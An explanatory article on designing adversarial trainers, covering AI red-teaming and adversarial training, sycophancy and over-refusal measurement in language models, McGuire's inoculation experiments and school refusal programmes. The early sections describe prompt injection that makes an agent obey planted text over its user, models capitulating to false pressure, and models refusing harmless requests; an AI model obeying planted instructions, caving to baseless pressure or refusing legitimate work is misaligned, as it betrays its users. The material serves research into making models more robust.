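# How to design adversarial trainers that teach resistance without teaching capitulation

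## What an adversarial trainer does, and how its lessons can go wrong

An adversarial trainer is an opponent that a person or a model practises against. The trainer supplies challenges, and the trainee learns from them. A boxer has a sparring partner, a law student sits through a mock cross-examination, and a company that builds a language model uses a second model to attack it before outsiders do. Psychologists have used such opponents to protect people's beliefs from persuasion, schools have used them to teach adolescents to say no, and engineers have used them to harden image classifiers, Go programs and chatbots.

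What the trainee learns depends on how the opponent behaves and how the designer scores the exchange. The aim is usually for it to hold firm against empty pressure but still change its mind when given a good reason. It may instead learn that giving way ends the argument, or that saying no is the safe reply to any challenge.

### The training loop

Suppose a debating student has to defend the claim that the city should close its centre to cars, and her coach argues the other side. Some of his objections are sound, such as sales figures from a similar city whose shops lost trade. Others are bluster, such as "nobody serious believes that any more". After she replies, the coach tells her which objections were sound and how well she met them, and she adjusts. The coach also adjusts, bringing harder objections the next week based on what troubled her.

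*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine version that OpenAI runs on a very large scale. An attacker model practises prompt injection, planting text in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent reading it obeys the planted text instead of its user. Each round starts with an ordinary job for a defender model. The program picks a place where the attacker may write and a goal for it to pursue. The attacker tests drafts on the defender, then submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn no reward. Otherwise, the program inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on. It rewards the attacker for causing a genuine failure, and the defender for resisting and for finishing its original job. Both models are then updated before the next round.

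The requirement to finish the job matters because a defender scored only on resistance could get a perfect score by never opening an email.

Co-training updates both the attacker and the defender in a single run, while in self-play one model, or copies of it, plays both roles. Wallace and colleagues use "self-play" more loosely, since their attacker faces a collection of defenders. In their controlled tests, defenders trained against a learning attacker were harder to fool with new attacks than defenders trained against a frozen one.

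### The objective

The standard mathematical statement of the goal comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted a network that would classify a picture correctly even after an attacker had slightly altered its pixels. They wrote the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

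Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the defender's adjustable parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the defender's answer gets worse. The formula reads from the inside out. The attacker picks the alteration $\delta$ from the permitted set $S$ that makes the loss largest. The defender then chooses $\theta$ to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over all pictures.

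Adversarial training works, at least for small images. After ordinary training, one network correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered handwritten digits but only 6.4% of digits altered by a simple attack. After training against a strong attacker, the same kind of network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits and 89.3% under the most damaging attack tested.

This loss assumes that the correct label $y$ stays the same whatever the attacker does. The assumption is reasonable for pictures, because $S$ allows only changes too small to turn a 3 into an 8. It is false for arguments, because the coach's sales figures may show that the student is wrong, which changes the right answer. A student who minimised the loss perfectly would have learned to ignore her coach. Designers who want her to accept good arguments have to add a term for inputs she should accept. *Learning to Attack and Defend*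 (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mixes harmless requests into the defender's training and rewards helpful answers to them, to rule out a strategy of refusing everything.

In work on images, calculus shows which way to adjust each parameter. A judge's verdict on a finished conversation doesn't provide that information, so work on language models relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In the variant that Bullwinkel and colleagues use, the model makes several attempts at the same task. The program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the differences are all zero and the model learns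 nothing from that task.

### What the trainee may come away with

Capitulation is giving way to pressure that offers no good reason, as when the student drops her case because the coach sneers at it, or a model complies with a request it should decline. Blanket refusal is rejecting good and bad challenges alike. People also call it stubbornness, or over-refusal when the challenge is a request. Discernment is the ability to tell good challenges from bad ones. It includes warranted updating, which is changing one's answer because the challenge carries real evidence.

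For requests, engineers track these outcomes with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that make a model produce what it should not, and benign compliance is the share of harmless requests, often ones that look harmful, that it answers. For factual questions, *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) starts with questions that a model answers correctly in neutral conditions, then adds unsupported insistence from a user, a passage supporting a different answer, or both. The test counts keeping the original answer despite the passage as stubbornness. When both are present, the original answer, the user's answer and the passage's answer all differ, so the reply shows which one the model followed. But the passages are deliberately counterfactual, so the test rewards following supplied evidence even when the model remembered the right answer.

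Counting capitulations also requires a control, because models change their answers even without pressure, and only the excess over that baseline is capitulation. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4–11% of their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?" and 15–34% under explicit false pressure. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), an early checkpoint of the open model OLMo-3 7B had a mean probability of 0.46 of abandoning, after a neutral turn, a verdict that the researchers had written for it.

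### Why a resistance score is not enough

Most tests of resistance count how many bad challenges the trainee rejects. That count cannot separate discernment from blanket refusal. Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how well an observer picks out a signal from noise, and the same theory can be used to separate the two here.

Call it a hit when the trainee accepts a good challenge and a false alarm when it accepts a bad one, and write $H$ and $F$ for the two rates. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.9)\approx 1.28$ and $z(0.1)\approx -1.28$. Then

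$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

The quantity $d'$ measures discernment and is zero for a trainee that treats good and bad challenges the same. The quantity $c$ measures response bias. It is positive for a trainee that leans towards rejecting challenges and negative for one that leans towards accepting them. Three invented trainees illustrate both measures.

| Trainee | Accepts good challenges | Accepts bad challenges | Resistance score | $d'$ | $c$ |
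|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 90% | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0 | −1.28 |

A and B tie on resistance, but A is what the coach hoped for, while B has mostly learned to say no. Adding a few good challenges to the test barely separates them. If one challenge in twenty is good, A makes the right call 90% of the time and B 86.5%. With equal numbers of good and bad challenges, A scores 90% and B 55%. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) produced a real pair like this from one model. Both versions hardly ever flipped after "Are you sure?", but one accepted 69% of good corrections and the other 14%.

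Commercial models differ in similar ways. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) showed ten of them computer-generated images with known answers and then challenged their responses, mostly by asserting a false answer where the model had been right and the true one where it had been wrong. On the simplest questions, which ask only what is visible, Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 71% of its right answers and accepted 72% of the corrections, much like trainee C. Grok 4.6 gave up 2% and accepted 29%, which is closer to trainee B. These comparisons are loose because the rates are raw, each model's two rates come from different sets of questions (the ones it got right and the ones it got wrong), and most of the challenges contained no evidence, so a model could judge them only by looking at the image again. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rates of both capitulation and accepted corrections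 after Jawaid and colleagues pooled all the questions and subtracted the changes that occurred without any challenge.

A single accuracy figure can also hide the split. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two small models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a benchmark about when to call a software tool. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

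Bias also seems much easier to shift than discernment. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured how often 13 models refused safe and unsafe requests under different standing instructions. It counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit, so its bias has the opposite sign to the one above. Every model refused more readily when instructed to refuse than when instructed to answer. The ability to separate safe from unsafe requests changed less, and in no consistent direction, though the three commercial models faced only about 30 requests each. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were machine-written, and the prompt stated what share of them were. Raising that share from 20% to 80% shifted bias in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, and $d'$ in three. Dong and colleagues shifted bias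 by adjusting a model's internal activations, without significantly changing its discernment, which they call sensitivity. Discernment improved when they trained the model on correctly labelled examples.

These experiments don't involve practice against an opponent, but they make it likely that a badly designed trainer will mostly shift the trainee's bias, and that the designer will mistake that shift for improved skill.

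### How practice could teach the wrong lesson

An adversarial trainer could teach a bad lesson in several ways that seem plausible enough to test. The most mechanical is through imitation, a common way to train language models, in which the program shows the model a transcript and makes every word of it more probable. If an attacker produces thousands of conversations in which the defender finally gives in, and someone trains the defender to imitate the full transcripts, that training makes giving in more likely. Reinforcement learning should be less exposed to this, since a lost exchange scores badly and the update makes it less likely to recur. The risk comes from reusing logs of successful attacks as examples to imitate, and attacking programs are built to produce those logs.

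A trainer can also be right every time. If the coach raises only objections that turn out to be sound, conceding always pays, and the student has no reason to check. The opposite route leads to blanket refusal: every challenge is wrong, so rejecting always pays. Signal detection theory explains why both should be expected even of a trainee with excellent discernment. If a share $p$ of the challenges is good and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the bias that yields the most right calls is

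$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The best bias is zero when good and bad challenges are equally common. If only one in twenty of trainee A's practice challenges is good, its best bias rises to about 1.15. At that bias it accepts only 55% of good challenges and under 1% of bad ones, and its practice score rises from 90% to 97%. Its $d'$ has not changed. It has adapted to the mix of challenges in practice, and it will be too stubborn elsewhere. As $p$ falls towards zero, the best bias grows without limit, and as $p$ rises towards one, the best policy is to accept everything.

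Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained small open models either only to resist pressure or only to update on evidence. Each kind of training damaged the other skill in some cases but not all. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained only to keep correct answers under pressure gave them up 32.9 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but it also corrected wrong answers 49 to 54 points less often when it saw evidence. Another copy, trained only to update on evidence, corrected wrong answers to algebra problems 15.0 points more often when given a reference note, but it also gave up right answers to mere insistence 11.7 points more often. On questions about obscure people and things, however, either kind of training improved both behaviours in the same model. Training Qwen3-8B, which yielded least at the outset, to resist pressure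 made it yield more on all four datasets, a result that the base-rate argument does not predict. One-sided practice is therefore risky, and the direction of its effect is uncertain in any given case.

The last of the four routes to capitulation, an opponent the trainee can never beat, is the most speculative. A student who loses every round may stop defending her case out of despair, but the evidence from machines points to different failures. Under the group scoring described above, a model that fails every attempt gets identical scores and learns nothing. Mądry and colleagues saw a worse result when they trained a very small network against a strong attacker. The network ended up giving the same answer to every picture, although ordinary training could have made it accurate. That looks more like blanket refusal than giving in.

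### What the designer can set

Difficulty is how often the trainer beats the trainee at the trainee's current level. Reinforcement learning works best at middling difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same result. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and either wins or loses each one. If its chance of winning each attempt is 1%, it loses all eight about 92% of the time. If its chance is 50%, all eight get the same result less than 1% of the time. Difficulty also falls as the trainee improves. An opponent that was hard in the first week is easy by the tenth, which is the main argument for letting the trainer learn too.

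Honesty has three senses that are easily confused. One is whether the trainer's challenges are sometimes right, which sets the share $p$ above. Including both right and wrong challenges does not guarantee that a model learns to tell them apart. When Ma and colleagues trained four models both to resist pressure and to update on evidence, each model still had at least one dataset on which the two behaviours did not improve together. They suggest this is because the behaviours involve many of the same neurons. On one dataset, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding to pressure were also among the 50 most involved in updating on evidence.

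Honesty also requires the scorer to label each challenge correctly. Wallace and colleagues report a small case in which the defender's rules banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker found it could win by asking for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. A defender trained on such a round learns to refuse a reasonable request.

Honesty covers whether the trainee knows this is practice. The debating student knows her coach is playing a part, so she can discount what he said once the session ends. A trainee that doesn't know this may still believe the trainer's false claims afterward. But knowing it may lead a trainee to treat the exercise as a game and behave differently when the pressure is real.

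Variety is the range of challenges the trainer brings. Without it, the trainee may overfit to one attacker, learning to beat that opponent without becoming harder for a new one to beat. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a quick one-step attack that was allowed to make large alterations. The networks learned to handle the attack's narrow output but showed no robustness to a stronger method. Go programs that their developers trained against a known exploit raise the same worry. The variety of an attacker's challenges also depends on the defenders it practices against. When Wallace and colleagues ran an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but it produced more varied ones when it had many different defenders to probe.

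## Weakened arguments: McGuire's inoculation experiments

Around 1960 the psychologist William McGuire, then at the University of Illinois, began to test practice of this kind on people. He suspected that people's firmest beliefs are often easy to overturn. He reasoned that people avoid arguments against what they believe, so they stay confident but never learn to answer objections. He compared them to someone who grows up in a germ-free house and has no resistance to infection. His inoculation theory holds that, just as a small dose of a disease can build resistance to it, meeting weakened arguments against a belief helps a person keep that belief when they later meet strong ones.

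### Beliefs nobody had attacked

McGuire needed beliefs that his students had never had to defend. He and a colleague, Demetrios Papageorgis, found them in health advice. According to Vinson's *Resistance to Persuasion* (1978), about three-quarters of the students they asked marked the top of a 15-point scale for statements like the one that brushing one's teeth after every meal is good. McGuire called these beliefs cultural truisms. They were also practical to study because a belief that starts near the top of the scale can fall a long way, which gives a defence plenty of damage to prevent.

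McGuire and Papageorgis published the first experiment in 1961, with 130 students. In one session the students worked on defences of several truisms. Supportive defences gave reasons for the belief, while refutational defences mentioned arguments against it and then answered them. Two days later the students read an essay attacking the belief, then marked how far they agreed with the belief. They thought they were taking a test of analytical thinking.

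In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) ran both defence and attack in a single two-hour session with 168 students. One of his truisms was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A refutational essay on this truism raised and answered the objections that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization among doctors. Some students then read an attack that developed these two objections at full strength, while others read one that made new objections, such as that check-ups turn people into hypochondriacs. The table gives the mean belief scores, out of 15, from both experiments.

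| What the students read | Attack two days later, same arguments | Attack at once, same arguments | Attack at once, new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defence nor attack | 12.62 | 12.44 | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 6.64 | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 7.39 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational defence, then attack | about 10.3 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both defences, then attack | – | 11.51 | 11.25 |

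(A supportive essay refutes nothing, so any attack after it is new; its score in the first column belongs to the same attacks that the other students faced.)

In the first experiment, a single attacking essay took students from near-certainty to below the middle of the scale. The refutational defence prevented about three-fifths of that loss, and the supportive defence about an eighth. Yet before any attack, students who had just read the supportive essays were the most confident of all, which McGuire called the paper tiger effect. Judging a trainer by how sure trainees feel at the end of the session will therefore favour the less effective one.

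The result has held up reasonably well. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. They used one old truism, on the benefits of antibiotics, and a new one, on the importance of investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supportive essays and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. The inoculated students had started slightly lower, so the final scores differed less than the falls did, at 11.51, 10.97 and 10.91 in the same order. On the antibiotics truism alone, which was tested with McGuire's original texts, inoculated students did not resist the attack significantly better than untreated ones.

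### From threat to counterargument

A student reads an essay saying that yearly check-ups might swamp the hospitals, and learns, perhaps for the first time, that somebody could object to them. Inoculation researchers call the sense that one's belief is vulnerable "threat", and in the theory it motivates her to prepare. The essay then answers the objection, a step called "refutational preemption", which gives her some material and an example of how to reply. Over the following days she looks for more reasons and tries out her own replies, so she has practised counterarguing by the time the attack comes. A supportive essay doesn't create this sense of threat. It tells her what she already finds obvious, and she pays it little attention.

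Modern inoculation messages usually open with a forewarning, an explicit notice that somebody will challenge the belief. Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, describe a message that warns teenagers about pressure from friends to smoke, raises a claim they may hear, such as "smoking isn't really bad for you", and then answers it.

The evidence that people go on to practise by themselves is weak. In one of the early experiments that Vinson reviews, McGuire asked students to write down answers to the attack. Inoculated students wrote somewhat more answers, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. High-school teachers with no training in judging arguments also rated their answers slightly higher, at 3.19 against 3.01 on a five-point scale.

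Another result fits the medical comparison poorly, because a vaccine does little for somebody who is already ill. In the single-session experiment, McGuire gave some students the defence after the attack, and it worked just as well. Students who read the refutation afterwards ended at 12.31, and those who read it first ended at 12.16. When defence and attack come minutes apart, the refutation may simply be a good reply to a particular essay. That would work in either order, and explaining it doesn't require threat or practice.

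### Getting the dose right

McGuire's rule was that the weakened argument should be one that "stimulates—without overcoming—" the recipient's defenses. People don't prepare for an argument too feeble to worry them, and one that is too strong persuades them. In his experiments he weakened the arguments mainly by answering them immediately, so the "dose" depends on both how alarming an objection is and how well the essay answers it.

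The rule is fairly well supported at both extremes. Supportive essays, which contain no counterarguments, protected people poorly. Full-strength counterarguments presented without a refutation lowered belief scores by between 2.2 and 6 points on average in the experiments above. People can even be persuaded by counterarguments they write themselves. In Foster's *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (1968), psychology students spent five minutes writing arguments against widely held beliefs, and nobody refuted them. Some students' opinions moved towards what they had written, and more had moved a week later.

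Inoculation that works may also do some harm that doesn't show up in the averages. Fransen and colleagues measured belief after the defensive essays and did not invite back the 188 students who scored below 10 on either truism. If the refuted objections badly shook some students' beliefs, those students were absent for the attack.

What happens between the two ends is much less clear. If threat motivates preparation, more threat should bring more resistance, at least until the argument starts to persuade people. Banas and Rains tested this in a 2010 meta-analysis, a statistical synthesis of experiments, covering 54 cases. Inoculation produced more resistance than either supportive messages or no treatment, but resistance did not rise significantly with threat or with how much people cared about the issue.

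Compton and van der Linden (2026), in *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, respond by treating threat as a threshold. The message has to produce enough threat to start the process, and any more adds nothing. Some early results fit this rather well. McGuire and Papageorgis found that forewarning students raised their mean belief after the attack from 10.93 to 11.67. Vinson notes that the whole gain came from students who had read supportive essays. The refuted objections had presumably already alarmed the others. In another experiment, reassurance weakened the supportive defence and left the refutational ones intact.

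Unless researchers can say beforehand how much threat is enough, a threshold protects the theory from failure, because they can attribute any disappointing result to too little threat. Some evidence also suggests that inoculation can work without threat. *The Role of Threat and Counterarguing in Therapeutic Inoculation* follows up an experiment in which inoculation messages changed and then protected the attitudes of people who had started out neutral or opposed. Threat and counterarguing rose only among people who had been in favour from the outset. The messages may simply have persuaded the rest. Compton (2021), in *Threat and/in inoculation theory*, acknowledges that some scholars now doubt whether threat plays any part in the process.

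A warning alone may produce much of inoculation's effect. Compton and Ivanov, in *Untangling Threat during Inoculation-Conferred Resistance to Influence*, found that the forewarning probably generates most of the threat in a standard message, though the refuted counterarguments generate some. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, cite a synthesis of 12 studies in which people who received only a warning were less persuaded than people who received none, with a mean correlation of .18. The advantage of full inoculation over no treatment in Banas and Rains's meta-analysis converts to a correlation of about .21. The gap is small, but I would not rely on its exact size because the figures come from different experiments on different topics.

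Warnings can also weaken the attitudes they are meant to protect. Compton and van der Linden describe an attempt to protect support for a political candidate by warning people about jokes on late-night television. The attempt failed, and in some cases support fell, perhaps because the warning made people wonder why such trivial jokes needed one.

### Arguments the trainee has not met before

The last column of the table shows overfitting. Refuting two objections did not protect students against two others, as they ended at 9.96, compared with 9.94 for students with no defence. Adding a supportive essay raised the score to 11.25. McGuire thought the refutation gave students a reason to want support for their belief, which the essay then provided. The essay brought no extra benefit against arguments that the defence had already answered.

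Yet an earlier experiment in the series, in which the attack came a week after the defence, had found good protection against new arguments. Undefended students fell to 5.73 after the attack, while students who had read refutations of other arguments ended at 8.70, not significantly worse than students who had read refutations of the same ones. McGuire suspected that the delay explained the difference, because people who have never defended a belief need a few days to find reasons for it. He predicted that protection against new arguments would grow at first and fade later, whereas protection against the same arguments would only fade, as people forgot the refutations.

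According to Vinson, McGuire's next experiment was largely consistent with this. Protection against the same arguments hardly weakened after two days but was clearly lower after seven. Protection against new arguments was stronger after two days than immediately. Supportive essays lost their small effect within two days.

Banas and Rains did not find this pattern in their meta-analysis of 54 cases. Refuting the arguments used in the later attack worked as well as refuting different ones, and resistance was about the same after a moderate delay as with no delay. Fransen and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis includes none of McGuire's experiments, because he reported too few statistics. Many of the later studies also concern disputed issues, on which people may already have supporting reasons and so not need days to gather them. If that is right, both findings can be correct, and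 the waiting period matters mainly for trainees who start without such reasons.

Compton and colleagues call the wider effect "umbrella protection". In one study they review, messages about unprotected sex also helped students maintain their attitudes to binge drinking. The protection has limits, though. Compton and van der Linden report that people whom researchers had warned about a sarcastic message resisted less well when they then received a literal one.

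### Reading a defence or writing one

A trainer can give trainees the answers or make them produce their own. McGuire and Papageorgis tried both in the first experiment. In the passive version, students read a finished refutation. In the active version, they saw the objections and wrote the refutation themselves, with or without an outline. According to the means Vinson reproduces, readers scored about 11.3 after the attack and writers about 9.3. Fransen and colleagues describe the two versions as giving the same results, which is hard to reconcile with those means. Foster notes that without an outline about half of the writers produced one argument or none, and that with an outline they mostly reworded it.

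A later experiment found that reading a defence worked better when the attack repeated the arguments in the defence, and writing one worked better when the attack used new arguments. McGuire reasoned that a reader leaves with answers to particular objections, while a writer leaves with an unpleasant sense of having no answers and goes looking for some. If so, the protection from writing should grow with time, and the protection from reading should fade as memory does. In the first experiment the writers had not caught up after two days, but the attack there used the same arguments as the defence, which favours readers.

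In a later review, *Vaccination against misinformation*, Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) summarize the research as showing that the active and passive forms are similarly effective, and Compton and colleagues read the meta-analysis the same way. Researchers now nearly always use the passive form, which is sensible for experiments because it is easier to standardize. As a result, they have mostly stopped studying the active form, in which the trainee does the practising.

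### How long the protection lasts

Banas and Rains found that resistance decayed when the attack came more than two weeks after the message. Buczel and colleagues cite some studies in which it lasted for weeks or months and others in which it did not. The longest test that Compton and colleagues review followed schoolchildren for up to 84 weeks after they watched anti-smoking videos. Some weak effects on their attitudes remained, but none on whether they intended to smoke.

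The obvious response is to repeat the treatment, like a booster injection, but there is little direct evidence for this. In a study that Compton and van der Linden discuss, a candidate's appearance on a late-night talk show strengthened the effect of an earlier written inoculation against criticism of that candidate. This is an unusual booster, because a friendly interview may just make people like the candidate more. Repeating the refutations, or giving people new objections to answer at intervals, would be closer to McGuire's idea of practice.

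### Beliefs that people already dispute

Using truisms made the experiments clean but their results hard to generalize. McGuire raised this problem himself, writing that people who know others disagree with them already have a motive to prepare. Supportive arguments might therefore work much better for them, and they might even avoid refutations that remind them of formidable objections.

Truisms also lose acceptance over time. When Vinson tested the belief about brushing teeth in 1978, students marked the top of the scale on only 20 of 80 forms. In a pilot study, Fransen and colleagues found that all of McGuire's original truisms had fallen below their cut-off of 13. Foster doubted the premise from the start. Her students could think of about as many arguments against truisms as against more debatable statements, though she did not judge how good the arguments were.

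The experiments on disputed beliefs give mixed support to McGuire's guess. Vinson describes a study by Pryor and Steinfatt in which supportive and refutational essays protected beliefs about equally well, whether the beliefs were moderately or strongly held. The strongly held ones were probably no longer truisms by then. Szybillo and Heslin (1973), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, tested defences on a controversial marketing issue and found that all of them helped, but refutational defences still worked better than supportive ones.

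The average effects agree with Szybillo and Heslin's result, but the margin is smaller. Inoculation beat supportive messages by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation in the meta-analysis and by about half a standard deviation in the replication with near-truisms. Refutation therefore seems worth using on disputed topics too, but a designer should expect a smaller benefit than the 1961 table suggests and should still include the supporting reasons.

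### True and false beliefs alike

The method does not depend on the belief being true. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had prepared the essays "without any necessary regard for the evidence". One of the beliefs he protected was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year. Health authorities have since dropped that advice, so the students he successfully inoculated were better able to resist a view that turned out to be right.

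The design also rewards stubbornness. Every objection in the defensive essays came with a rebuttal, and the experimenters counted any loss of belief after the attack as a failure of the defence.

One set of measurements is weak evidence that students did become more dismissive. In the experiment with a week's delay, students rated the credibility of the attack's arguments out of 70. The mean rating was 53.7 among students who had read no defence and 45.2 among those who had read refutations of the same arguments. Students who had read refutations of different arguments gave ratings that did not differ significantly from 45.2. This last group had read nothing against the arguments they were rating. They may have spent the week thinking up good replies, or become more suspicious of any criticism of the belief, which is a change in response bias.

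The same worry applies to a person's opinion of their own ability. In *Preempting Performance Challenges*, Jackson, Compton and colleagues (2015) gave 127 students a balancing task, during which a supposed expert gave them all the same criticism regardless of how well they did. Students who had read an inoculation message beforehand kept more confidence in their ability. They were right to discount the criticism because it carried no information, but they could not know that. The experiment gives no reason to think that they would have heeded accurate criticism after reading the message.

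Defenders of inoculation can answer that designers choose which beliefs to protect, and that most current work protects well-supported ones, such as the safety of vaccines. Designers are then responsible for judging correctly which beliefs are true. Another answer is to teach people to recognize manipulative techniques rather than to defend particular conclusions, as the makers of fake-news games try to do.

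The best reply comes from an experiment by Buczel and colleagues in which accepting a message was sometimes the correct response. Participants read short stories that contained a false detail and, in most cases, a later correction from a source that was expert, trustworthy or both. The quality of the source made no difference to people who had not been inoculated. Inoculated people relied less on the false detail when the source was both expert and trustworthy, and they believed that correction more. They had become more willing to accept a good correction, which a general habit of rejecting challenges would not produce.

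## Teaching children and adolescents to refuse

McGuire's students read or wrote essays on their own, and he then measured their beliefs. In schools, the pressure more often comes from a friend offering a cigarette, and the important outcome is whether the pupil takes it. Since the 1970s, researchers have therefore had pupils practise refusing while someone plays the friend. That person acts as an adversarial trainer, and some trials followed pupils for years to find out whether the practice changed their behaviour.

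### When children start to doubt, and when peers sway them

Children can tell good sources from bad ones at an early age. In the standard experiment, which *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes, a child watches one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly. When the two then disagree about something new, children from about the age of four tend to believe the person who was right before. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* reports that this tendency begins to appear at three, but adds that young children may be judging the person rather than the quality of the information.

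This early skill is not much help against a friend offering a cigarette. The inaccurate person in the experiment gains nothing from being believed, but the friend may want company. *Development of strategic social information seeking* reports that young children also favour people who resemble them, such as speakers with their own accent, when they have no other reason to choose. The people who offer adolescents cigarettes and beer are often very similar to them.

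Psychologists call the tendency to reject unwanted norms and pressure from people one's own age "resistance to peer influence." Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan measured it by questionnaire in more than 3,500 people aged 10 to 30 and found that it rose mainly between 14 and 18. The increase is probably modest. *Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception during development* used the same questionnaire on a much smaller, all-female sample and found no gap between adolescents and adults, perhaps because the sample was too small.

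Experiments also suggest that resistance to peers grows with age. In *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence*, researchers asked young people about helpful and antisocial acts, showed them ratings that supposedly came from other adolescents, and asked again. Between the ages of 11 and 18, older participants changed their answers less. But the younger ones had shifted towards more helping and less antisocial behaviour, so the older ones were resisting a good influence. That looks more like a change in response bias than better discernment, although the experiment did not test good advice against bad. Peers can also make each other more careful. In *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*, children gave more weight to teenagers' ratings than to adults' when the teenagers rated a situation as riskier than the children had.

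This suggests starting refusal practice shortly before pupils get real offers, using partners their own age, and making the offers harder as pupils get older, though the trials support only part of this plan.

### The smoking programmes

The psychologists Richard Evans and Alfred McAlister were among the first to adapt inoculation to smoking prevention, in what became known as social inoculation. Pupils face a weakened form of social pressure, rather than a weakened argument, and learn ways to resist it. This grew into the "social influences" approach, which adds lessons about advertising, family and how common smoking really is.

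Early results were encouraging. *Social Influences Approach To Smoking* compared resistance training with and without pupils acting as peer leaders, among 540 seventh graders (aged about 12 or 13). With peer leaders, the training markedly reduced the number who started smoking, experimentally or regularly, and had a weaker effect on alcohol and marijuana use. Without them, the effect on smoking was smaller and less consistent. Peer leaders who demonstrate how to refuse also show that they disapprove of smoking, so the pupils may have learned a norm along with the skill.

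The communication researcher Michael Pfau stayed closer to McGuire's method. He made the anti-smoking videos that had the 84-week follow-up and showed them to seventh graders in a Midwestern city. Compton and colleagues list a sample of 1,047 pupils. In the first year, the videos reduced the uptake of smoking only among pupils with low self-esteem. A benefit confined to one subgroup can easily arise by chance, and this one had disappeared by the end of the second year.

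The largest test was the Hutchinson trial in Washington state, which ran from 1984 to 1999. *Hutchinson Smoking Prevention Project* (2000) reports that researchers randomly assigned 40 school districts to a control group or a social-influences programme beginning in third grade, when children are about eight. They enrolled 8,388 children and still had data on 94% of them two years after high school. The programme made no detectable difference. In the last year of high school, 24.4% of girls in the programme districts smoked daily, against 24.7% in the control districts. For boys the figures were 26.3% and 26.7%, according to the Fred Hutch research centre's own announcement, *Landmark School-Based 'Social Influences' Smoking-Prevention Program Found Not to Work* (2000). Two years later the gaps were 1.4 points for girls and 2.6 for boys, in opposite directions, and neither was significant.

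The National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007) calls these findings "impossible to interpret", because the investigators never reported whether the programme had worked at earlier ages. If it had, pupils might need further practice in high school, but if it hadn't, the lessons themselves were at fault. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the result a success. The confidence intervals rule out a reduction in daily smoking of much more than a fifth by the end of school, but not a smaller one.

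D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), taught by police officers, reached far more American children than any of these. An earlier National Academies report on drug policy groups it with programmes that combine facts about drugs, resistance skills and lessons on norms. Several evaluations and two meta-analyses found it ineffective, even though its content looks much like that of programmes that have done well. A programme's components are therefore a poor guide to whether it works. Researchers need trials that separate the effects of the components to find out which ones matter.

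### Refusal skills or beliefs about peers

William Hansen, John Graham and Stewart Donaldson worked on the trial that came closest to doing this, the Adolescent Alcohol Prevention Trial in southern California. In *Preventing alcohol, marijuana, and cigarette use among adolescents* (1991), Hansen and Graham describe randomly assigning junior high schools to one of four programmes. The first taught pupils to refuse offers. The second, which the researchers called normative education, taught them that fewer of their peers drank, smoked or used marijuana than they thought, and that most of their peers disapproved. The third taught both, and the fourth taught only the consequences of using these substances.

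This design let the researchers compare all the schools that taught refusal with all those that didn't, and do the same for the norm lessons. A year later, the norm lessons had reduced alcohol, marijuana and cigarette use, but refusal training had no significant overall effect on any of them.

Hansen and Dusenbury (2004), in *Alcohol Use and Misuse*, report how much the figures changed. Every row except the last shows the rise between the two surveys, in percentage points.

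| Measure | Norm lessons | No norm lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever been drunk | 4 | 11 |
| Had ever drunk alcohol | 11 | 14 |
| Drank in the past week | under 3 | 5 |
| Had problems linked to alcohol | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Had ever used marijuana | 2.2 | 6.2 |
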